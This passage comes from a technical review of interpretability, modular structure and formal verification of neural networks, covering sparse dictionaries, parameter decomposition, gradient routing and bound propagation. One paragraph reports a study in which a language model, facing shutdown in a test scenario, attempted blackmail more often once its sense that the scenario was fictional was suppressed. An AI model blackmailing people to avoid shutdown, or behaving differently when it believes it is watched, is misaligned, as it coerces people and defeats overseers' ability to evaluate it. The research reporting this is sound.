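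Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination, but their method requires the analyst to know the main heads already. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, with and without the main heads present, and look for effects that are larger without them. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

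The repair is often incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), which later researchers describe as the most systematic study, concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. It traced part of the repair to the rescaling steps inside the network, and part to late neurons that normally oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed.

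Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition explains most of what looks like repair. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers then varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured the contribution E of each later component:

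$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. A sloping line fitted 68 of the 81 components they tested, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on when the signal disappeared would stay flat and then rise. In 52 of them γ was negative, so they already opposed the signal in the intact model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

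For example, suppose an early neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer, which causes a later neuron to subtract 1. Removing the early neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 rather than 3, even though no backup has taken over.

If this holds generally, it would help separate analysis, because a single number, γ, would summarise how one component responds to another. The weights also give a rough idea of γ's size, since a measure computed from them alone had a rank correlation with γ of 0.55 to 0.82 within each model. But the main test covered one task, and the researchers picked components whose weights connect them to words for truth and falsehood. The line also fits only within the normal range of the signal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a mixture of responses in another model, Pythia-410M. As ten heads were removed one after another, opposing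 heads opposed less and backup heads responded more strongly.

A network can repair itself without every part depending on every other. McGrath and colleagues describe layers as "relatively loosely coupled", because removing one usually affected only a few later ones. Removing the neurons for one language barely changed predictions in the others, which also suggests that some interference is small enough to ignore in practice.

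### A shared workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that part of the residual stream works as a common channel. They measured how a small change to the stream at each layer would affect the model's chance of writing each token, immediately or later, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. This gave them one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A change in the "spider" direction, for instance, makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

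The model uses these directions even for words it never writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. One swap can also affect many functions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. Of 192 such swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

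This can seem to count against modularity, because a part that writes "China" to a common channel may affect any later part that handles countries, so both interact with many other parts. The weights also suggest this kind of sharing. The next layer's neurons amplify J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones, and some attention heads specialise in copying J-space directions between tokens.

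On the other hand, a shared channel is easy to inspect if it is narrow. Only about 25 of these directions were typically active at a time, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the stream. To test how much information passes outside the channel, the researchers built a direction for each unspoken intermediate step, such as "spider", without using the J-space, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part changed it in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when the researchers kept the swap from changing the J-space. For these questions, nearly all the relevant information passed through the narrow channel.

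Other tasks bypass the J-space. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" there changed the model's answer about which language a passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. When it had to break lines at a regular width, it kept track of the number of characters without that number appearing in the J-space. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions ruined multi-step reasoning but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The paper provides no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules.

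The J-space is therefore a good place to look for deliberate reasoning, but it isn't a complete interface. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in the J-space. Removing those directions reduced how often the model called the situation a test from 71% of runs to 3%, and increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. But Gurnee and colleagues caution that a misaligned behaviour might run outside the J-space if it is practised enough, as character counting does.

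## Finding parts after training, and training networks to have them

When researchers removed the neurons for one academic subject, the model got worse at other subjects too. Either the network has no separate parts for these subjects, or neurons are the wrong units. Suppose two neurons respond to two features, f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>, as follows:

$$n_1 = f_1 + f_2, \qquad n_2 = 2f_1 + f_2$$

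Zeroing either neuron damages both features. But n<sub>2</sub> − n<sub>1</sub> equals f<sub>1</sub>, and 2n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub> equals f<sub>2</sub>, so an analyst can use these combinations to remove one feature and leave the other intact. Superposition makes suitable combinations harder to find because there are more features than neurons.

Some researchers look for better units in trained networks, while others change the training so that separate parts form in places they choose.

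### Sparse dictionaries and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features in the vectors that a network produces at one point, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Researchers run the network on a large amount of text, record these vectors, and train a small second network to compress and rebuild them. For each vector h, the second network scores a long list of possible features, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds h from the features that remain:

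$$f = \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(W_E h + b)), \qquad \hat{h} = D f$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W<sub>E</sub>, b and D to make the rebuilt vector ĥ as close as possible to h. In the resulting dictionary, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and f shows which features are active on a given token. The dictionary can have many more features than h has dimensions, so it can include overlapping directions.

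A sparse autoencoder finds features at one point in the network but doesn't show how the network computes them. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, again using only a few active features. Researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder and trace which features led to which. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the output of several layers.

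These replacements lose some of the network's ability. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much remains as a share of training compute. If the altered model predicts text only as well as the original did 10% of the way through its training, the replacement has recovered 10%. The paper cites that figure for GPT-4 with one layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. The measure is harsh, because a model's predictions improve most early in training and only slightly after that.

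The list of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for animals, while a larger one has separate features for dogs, cats and horses. This is called feature splitting. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have one feature for every example in its training text. It would then reproduce the layer's outputs without revealing anything about how the layer works. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged their transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion, so a count of parts made this way partly reflects the size of the dictionary.

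### An attribution graph covers one prompt

With a dictionary of features, researchers can trace how the features active on a prompt led to the model's answer. An attribution graph has a point for each active feature and an arrow for each influence of one feature on another. A common estimate of the influence of feature i on a later feature j is

$$A_{i \to j} = f_i \cdot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial f_i}$$

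The weight of the arrow from feature i to feature j is the strength of i multiplied by the response of j to a small change in i. Researchers usually drop the weakest arrows and try to interpret the rest.

Suppose a network computes a third feature by the rule f<sub>3</sub> = max(0, 2f<sub>1</sub> − 3f<sub>2</sub>). Three prompts would give these arrows:

| Prompt | f<sub>1</sub> | f<sub>2</sub> | f<sub>3</sub> | Arrow from f<sub>1</sub> | Arrow from f<sub>2</sub> |
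|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The graph for prompt A doesn't show that the second feature can suppress the third. The graph for prompt C has no arrows, although the second feature turns the third off. A programmer who records one run of a program has the same problem, because the record contains only the branches that run took. A procedure summary corresponds to the rule for f<sub>3</sub>, which covers every prompt. Collecting more graphs helps only if the prompts include the cases that matter.

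Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an attribution graph alone isn't enough to compute a model's output, because it records the strength of an influence but not the function behind it. The estimated strength can also be misleading for the very prompt it describes. If an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change in the scores has almost no effect, but removing the feature behind those scores might have a large effect.

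In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs for production models from the features of cross-layer transcoders. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), this method has found circuits (sets of connected components that together perform a task) for a variety of behaviours, but it doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The method also gives "global weights", which connect features in the same way on every prompt and would be the natural starting point for a summary. But Gao and colleagues describe these weights as quite noisy, so researchers have to restrict the graph to one prompt to get a clean circuit.

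### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights instead of training a substitute for its layers. The first two versions, from January and June 2025, were tested mainly on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 version handles a small language model. It starts by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

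Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming vector points along one direction, V<sub>c</sub>, and outputs a proportional amount of another direction, U<sub>c</sub>. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A matrix can be divided like this in infinitely many ways, so the method searches for a division in which the model needs only a few subcomponents for each token. A second network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each subcomponent an importance g<sub>c</sub> between 0 and 1 for each token. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number m<sub>c</sub> from g<sub>c</sub> to 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1.

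Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances together. It penalises changes in the model's output, the number of important subcomponents per token, and subcomponents that are important on many tokens. It uses random values of m<sub>c</sub> and also searches for the values that change the output most.

Trying many combinations of subcomponents prevents two kinds of mistake. The first is overlooking subcomponents that cancel out. If one adds 5 to an answer's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed them together would count both as unimportant. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so a method that tries many combinations counts both as important. The second mistake is dividing the network into a separate subcomponent for every training example, as in the worst case of feature splitting. Trying many combinations rules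 this out because switching on the subcomponents for other examples would ruin the output.

If the method works, explanations of separate prompts can be combined. Let S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> be the important subcomponents for prompts x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and let f(x | S) be the model's output when it uses only the subcomponents in S. Then

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

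and the same holds for x<sub>2</sub>. Unlike the frame rule, this is only an approximation, and training may or may not achieve it.

The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and neuron layers, but not the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back. The method used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents available, and an average of 205 were important for each token. In further runs with half to four times as many subcomponents available, the number used stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, so this method doesn't seem to split features as transcoders do.

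| Subcomponents used | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, each at a random permitted strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With the same number of active parts, the decomposition reproduced the model better than transcoders trained the usual way. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they weren't trained for.

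Bushnaq and colleagues found a larger weakness when they searched for damaging combinations of subcomponents that the method had classified as unimportant. They measured how far the altered model's predictions were from the original's, on a scale where 0 means they agree. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160, at which point the two models had practically nothing in common.

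Full robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a thorough search can find combinations of many unused subcomponents whose small amounts of interference add up to a significant effect. The researchers suggest requiring robustness only to the combinations that people would want to remove in practice, but the analysis would then no longer be sound.

Parameter decomposition is closer to a procedure summary than an attribution graph is, because the subcomponents are the same for every input and add up to nearly all of the network's weights. However, the neurons apply a non-linear function to the combined output of many subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how subcomponents interact there. To explain a behaviour, they still draw attribution graphs for single prompts.

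In one case, the model had to close the angle bracket in `< u , v`. The researchers reduced the full, far more intricate graph to 14 subcomponents. Removing two of these from the original model lowered the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.046 and made other closing marks, such as a round bracket, more likely. So these two seem to help select the type of bracket.

They also tested whether they could change one part without disturbing the rest, which is what Parnas wanted from a module. They edited the output of a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model completed more of them as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than this edit. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more across the whole dataset. The researchers chose emoticons because only a few subcomponents seemed to handle them,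 so other edits may be harder.

### A claim about 70 billion parameters

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, by Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), describes much larger circuits. Their method builds an attribution graph, clusters its features into a hierarchy, and uses another neural network to choose which clusters to search. They report a circuit for modular arithmetic in a model with 70 billion parameters; the reported circuit has 347 features and 8,923 connections, and preserves 82% of the model's behaviour.

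This percentage is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy, which the paper never gives. A circuit could score 82% by getting only 1.64% of the sums right if the full model got 2% right. The circuits also leave out attention, although only attention can bring the two numbers in a sum together. The "transcoders" rebuild their own input, so they are sparse autoencoders, and they leave 15–20% of the variation unexplained.

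Some of the reported running times can't be right. The search on the largest model takes 28,400 seconds (about 8 hours) in one table and 28.4 hours in another. The paper also reports a four-hour exhaustive search on GPT-2 small, but the dictionary for that model has 6,144 features, and no computer could try all 2<sup>6144</sup> sets of them. The search must have covered a much smaller space, which the paper doesn't describe. So these results are not good evidence that researchers can extract circuits from models of this size.

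### Penalties that encourage clusters

The most direct way to train a network with separate parts is to penalise connections between them. Filan and colleagues did this with eigenvalues calculated from the network's graph of connections. The k-th smallest eigenvalue is close to zero when the graph nearly falls into k pieces. They added the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues to the training loss of a network with three layers of 64 neurons, which classified handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The ten networks trained with this penalty were more clustered than ten trained without it, and lost little accuracy. They used small networks because the eigenvalues take a lot of computation in large ones.

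Their cheaper method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of c labels at random. It multiplies every weight between differently labelled neurons by a number β below 1, and every weight between neurons with the same label by

$$1 + (1 - \beta)(c - 1)$$

With four labels and β = 0.5, weights between groups are halved and weights within groups are multiplied by 2.5, so the average size stays the same. The network is then trained as usual. Scaling the weights this way also made simple networks more clustered, with little loss of accuracy, but clusters are still only indirect evidence of separate functions.

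### Choosing where the network stores knowledge

Gradient routing lets developers decide which part of a network learns from which text. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues apply a mask to the gradients for each piece of training data, so that the data can change only the weights they have chosen for it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version for removing dangerous knowledge, and tested it on harmless stand-ins such as biology articles from Wikipedia. They set aside a few neurons and one attention head in each layer for biology and trained the network as follows:

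| Training text | Running the network | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Only the biology part |
| Labelled as something else | Biology part switched off | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

After training, they set the biology part to zero. The second row matters because it trains the rest of the network to work without that part.

The labels don't have to be complete. Once the biology part has learned some biology, unlabelled biology articles mostly change that part too. One test of this used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage stayed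 between 0.5% and 2% even when as much as 40% of the Spanish had no label. Leakage was higher in smaller models, so the method may work better in larger ones, but the largest model in this test was still tiny.

The biology experiment used a model with 254 million parameters. At the same performance on other topics, the method removed more biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data, even when medicine, chemistry and environmental science were left out too. It needed about 5–6% more computation. Bringing the model's biology knowledge back to normal took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge once training is over. Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction loss, so they can't tell whether the model would fail at practical tasks. They also expect a user could still supply the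 missing facts in a prompt.

This separation is one-way, because the rest of the network has learned to work without the biology part, but the biology part still depends on the rest. To understand how the model answers a biology question, an analyst would have to study both. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) similarly separates neurons that memorise particular examples from neurons that learn general patterns.

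### Experts

Many language models already have a kind of built-in division. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several groups of neurons, called experts, and a small router. The router scores the experts for each token, and only the K highest-scoring ones run:

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert i and p<sub>i</sub>(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The design saves computation and provides some exact isolation, because an expert that doesn't run for a token adds nothing to that token in that layer. But the expert may run for an earlier token, and attention can then carry its output forward. All the experts also read the same residual stream.

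The ordinary prediction loss doesn't require each expert to handle a subject that people would recognise, so removing an expert may not remove a subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for models whose existing experts already contain hazardous knowledge. It trains a separate set of target experts to take over that knowledge, using masks much like those of Shilov and colleagues. Both hazardous and general text update the routers, but hazardous text otherwise updates only the target experts, and general text only the original ones. The routers can't select the target experts for general text. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts is meant to fade from disuse, and developers can then delete the target experts. Attention and the other shared parts stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain.

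### Networks with few connections

In a dense transformer whose residual stream has 768 numbers, each neuron has 768 incoming weights and 768 outgoing ones. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all of these weights are zero. After each training step, their method keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The fraction it keeps falls gradually from all of the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the stream, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many places.

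The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task.

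The quotation-mark circuit needs just nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

A more complicated circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Like a procedure summary, this explanation applies beyond the prompts that the researchers studied. It predicts that the model could fail on long nested lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200, which might fall below the threshold. The model did fail on such lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in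 the same way. Adding an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list also caused an error, as the explanation predicted.

These circuits are connected to the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, including the nine that the circuit uses. The main components of the list circuit have 283, and components that the researchers left out of their explanation account for another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think someone could find the quotation-mark circuit by following its connections, without knowing the task in advance, but they doubt this would work for the list circuit.

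A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in dense models. It also notes that a single weight can do different things in different circuits.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues haven't scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable, and they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

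They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model's activations and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These early results show that some features correspond in the two models, but not that the dense model computes them in the same way.

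### From a part to an interface

Of all these methods, sparse weights come closest to an enforced interface like a Rust signature, because a missing connection is missing for every input. An analyser could read from the weights which parts of the stream each neuron uses and changes, much as Oh and colleagues' tool does for each statement in a program.

The other methods enforce less. A router keeps unselected experts out of the calculation, but only for one token in one layer. Gradient masks control which parameters labelled text can update during training, but in the finished network the biology neurons can read the whole stream and write to any part of it. Parameter decomposition offers something like a contract that the model can do without any combination of its unimportant subcomponents, but a long enough search finds a combination that violates it.

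A list of connections is also only part of an interface. The wiring of the list circuit shows which components can affect one another, but not that the circuit works only on short enough text. A contract would state that limit as a precondition, and somebody would then have to prove from the weights that the circuit works whenever the precondition holds.

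## Proving properties of a network layer by layer

To prove a contract from a network's weights, a verifier has to cover every input that meets the precondition, usually infinitely many. The most direct compositional method treats each layer as a procedure, with a summary that turns bounds on the layer's inputs into bounds on its outputs. The verifier chains these summaries from the first layer to the last.

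### Interval propagation

The simplest bounds are ranges, the same abstraction as in the analysis of the loop that counts to 1000. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b and applies ReLU. If the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

$$l' = \text{ReLU}(W^+ l + W^- u + b) \quad \text{and} \quad u' = \text{ReLU}(W^+ u + W^- l + b)$$

Here W<sup>+</sup> is W with its negative entries set to zero, and W<sup>−</sup> is W with its positive entries set to zero. A sum is smallest when the inputs with positive weights are as low as possible and those with negative weights are as high as possible. For example, if a neuron computes 2x<sub>1</sub> − 3x<sub>2</sub> + 1 and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the sum is between −2 and 3, so the output after ReLU is between 0 and 3.

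Propagating interval bounds layer by layer is sound, and according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), bounding a whole network this way takes only as much computation as running it twice.

### Twenty rotations

The bounds can still be useless. Suppose each layer rotates a two-dimensional input by 45 degrees:

$$x' = \frac{x - y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y' = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

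The problem appears even without ReLU, so these layers have none. Each of the two input coordinates can be anything from −1 to 1, so the inputs form a square.

| Layers | True set | True range of each coordinate | Range from interval propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Square | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | Diamond | −1.41 to 1.41 | −1.41 to 1.41 |
| 2 | Square | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 4 | Square | −1 to 1 | −4 to 4 |
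| 20 | Square | −1 to 1 | −1,024 to 1,024 |

Each layer widens the bounds by a factor of √2, so after 20 layers they are (√2)<sup>20</sup> = 1,024 times as wide. The true set after 20 layers is the original square, so the bounds enclose an area about a million times too large.

Keeping a separate range for each coordinate loses the relation between them. After one layer, x and y can each reach √2, but not both at once, because |x| + |y| is never more than √2. The ranges still include the point (√2, √2), which the next layer would move to (0, 2). The bound on y therefore grows to 2, although no input produces that value.

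Interval propagation gives the tightest possible ranges for each layer, given the ranges it receives, so a better analysis of any single layer wouldn't help. Precision is lost because each layer's analysis passes only ranges to the next. If a verifier multiplies the two layers' matrices first, the result sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and the bounds don't widen at all. But a real network has a ReLU or another non-linear function between its matrices, so the verifier can't simply multiply them.

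### Linear bounds and splitting into cases

The CROWN family of methods keeps some of the relations by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a neuron's input z is always positive or always negative on the inputs under study, ReLU is already a straight line there. Otherwise z lies between a negative l and a positive u, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) gives the bounds

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

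The verifier starts from the network's output and substitutes these bounds backwards, layer by layer, until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the input. Any α in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust α by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), where x is between −1 and 1, and the output is the first neuron minus the second, so it is always 0. Interval propagation tracks only that each neuron is between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1. With α = ½, both neurons have the linear lower bound x/2 and upper bound (x + 1)/2. The x/2 terms cancel in the subtraction, which tightens the output bounds to −½ and ½.

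To remove the remaining error, the verifier can split the problem at x = 0. For positive x, both neurons return x, and for negative x, both return 0. The linear bounds are then exact and show that the output is 0 in both cases. Branch-and-bound repeats this split only for cases that the current bounds can't settle.

In the worst case, every split doubles the work. If 100 neurons could each be on or off, there are up to 2<sup>100</sup> cases, about 10<sup>30</sup>, so practical tools depend on settling large groups of cases early. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a verifier that processes tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports a way to tighten the bounds that reduced the number of cases by 96% in some instances.

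These methods gain precision by treating layers less independently. The backward substitution passes through every earlier layer, and the lines for each neuron depend on l and u, which depend on the inputs under study. A verifier therefore has to compute new bounds for every new set of inputs, whereas the taint summary of `quote` worked for every caller.

Verifiers can also run out of memory on large networks. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Duong, Shriver and colleagues, addresses this by splitting the verification of a network into a sequence of smaller problems for an existing verifier. Each problem needs an assumption about what it receives from the others, which the method finds by repeated refinement.

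### What verifiers can prove in 2026

An annual competition tests these tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

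| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

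The table doesn't show that large networks are easier. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the transformer problems allow every pixel to change slightly, and the organisers of that benchmark removed the ones that a basic method could already prove. Still, these transformers are tiny. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the best result that can be trusted left 77 of the 200 problems open. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the benchmark contains almost no false properties, so it can't expose a tool that claims too much, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.)

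Most of the properties concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays correct for every input within a small distance of one chosen example. In the transformer problems, each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its full range. Each proof covers one photograph and its near-copies, so the verifier has to start again for the next photograph.

A few benchmarks cover every input a system could receive. In one, a network certifies that a controller keeps a machine within safe limits, and the property must hold in every state the machine can be in. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of these problems, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

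The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. Language models have evidently made verifiers easier to write, but they haven't yet removed the difficulty of the hard problems. Vibecheck proved only 111 of the transformer problems.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) found that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but that a network can learn weights that make them tight. Training for tight bounds tends to lower accuracy. One recent classifier for small photographs, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, correctly classifies 57.2% of test images and is provably robust on 35.5%. Ladner and colleagues include it among six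 networks trained this way. Even for these networks, 2,994 of 60,000 robustness problems were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Competition tools work from a network's weights, without using an explanation of what the network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether understanding a network's mechanism makes proofs about it shorter. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64<sup>4</sup> inputs, about 17 million.

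Each model's attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the input contains 50 and 45, the 50 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as the 45. The models are most likely to make mistakes when the largest numbers are close together.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a minimum accuracy from the weights and an argument that the answer is never too high. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. They compared 102 strategies, including these:

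| Strategy | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
| Check only combinations of up to three numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

It is enough to check three numbers at a time because attention computes a weighted average. For the input 7, 12, 30, 9, these are the largest (30), the last (9) and one of the others. If the model is right on every sequence made from 30, 9 and 7, and on every sequence made from 30, 9 and 12, it must also be right on the original input. Checking three numbers at a time makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

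To shorten the proof further, the researchers used the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers. They grouped all the numbers well below the largest and assumed the worst case for the whole group, so the program didn't have to check each one.

The correction in the last two rows addresses the same kind of loss as in the rotation example. Suppose a program needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately is faster, but it lets y take one value in f and another in g, which never happens in the model. The researchers instead averaged g for each y and added that average to f before minimising. This keeps most of the relation between the two parts, and it doubled the proven accuracy with about the same number of operations.

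A more accurate understanding also led to better proofs. Some proof strategies describe the head's attention with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Proofs of the same kind tended to prove a higher accuracy for models that fitted this pattern more closely.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was error without any known structure. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. If the program multiplies them first and then replaces the result with the single pattern, the error is small. Simplifying each matrix separately would be quicker, but the error bound must then allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing about accuracy.

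In the real model, the errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but the researchers know of no short argument for this and suspect that often none exists. Interference in superposition has the same gap between typical and worst-case error. Gross and colleagues suggest that future methods might only estimate the typical error, in which case they would no longer produce proofs.

Later studies have extended the method, but not to whole language models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, as in adding hours on a clock. A new explanation of these networks led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did, so proofs can help researchers choose between competing explanations of a mechanism.

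*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model. It starts from a crosscoder, a dictionary like a sparse autoencoder's that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one list of features. The proof bounds the error ε<sub>l</sub> of the dictionary's description at layer l:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

K<sub>l</sub> is the largest factor by which layer l can stretch the distance between two vectors, and δ<sub>l</sub> is the error that layer adds. If K is 2 at every layer, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1,000 after 20 layers. Much of the added error comes from several features affecting the same neuron.

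The researchers reduced this interaction by penalising it while training the crosscoder. In a small story-writing model, the strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The method gives meaningful bounds for a single layer of neurons, but the bounds for the full model are still too loose to guarantee anything.

### Layers as interfaces

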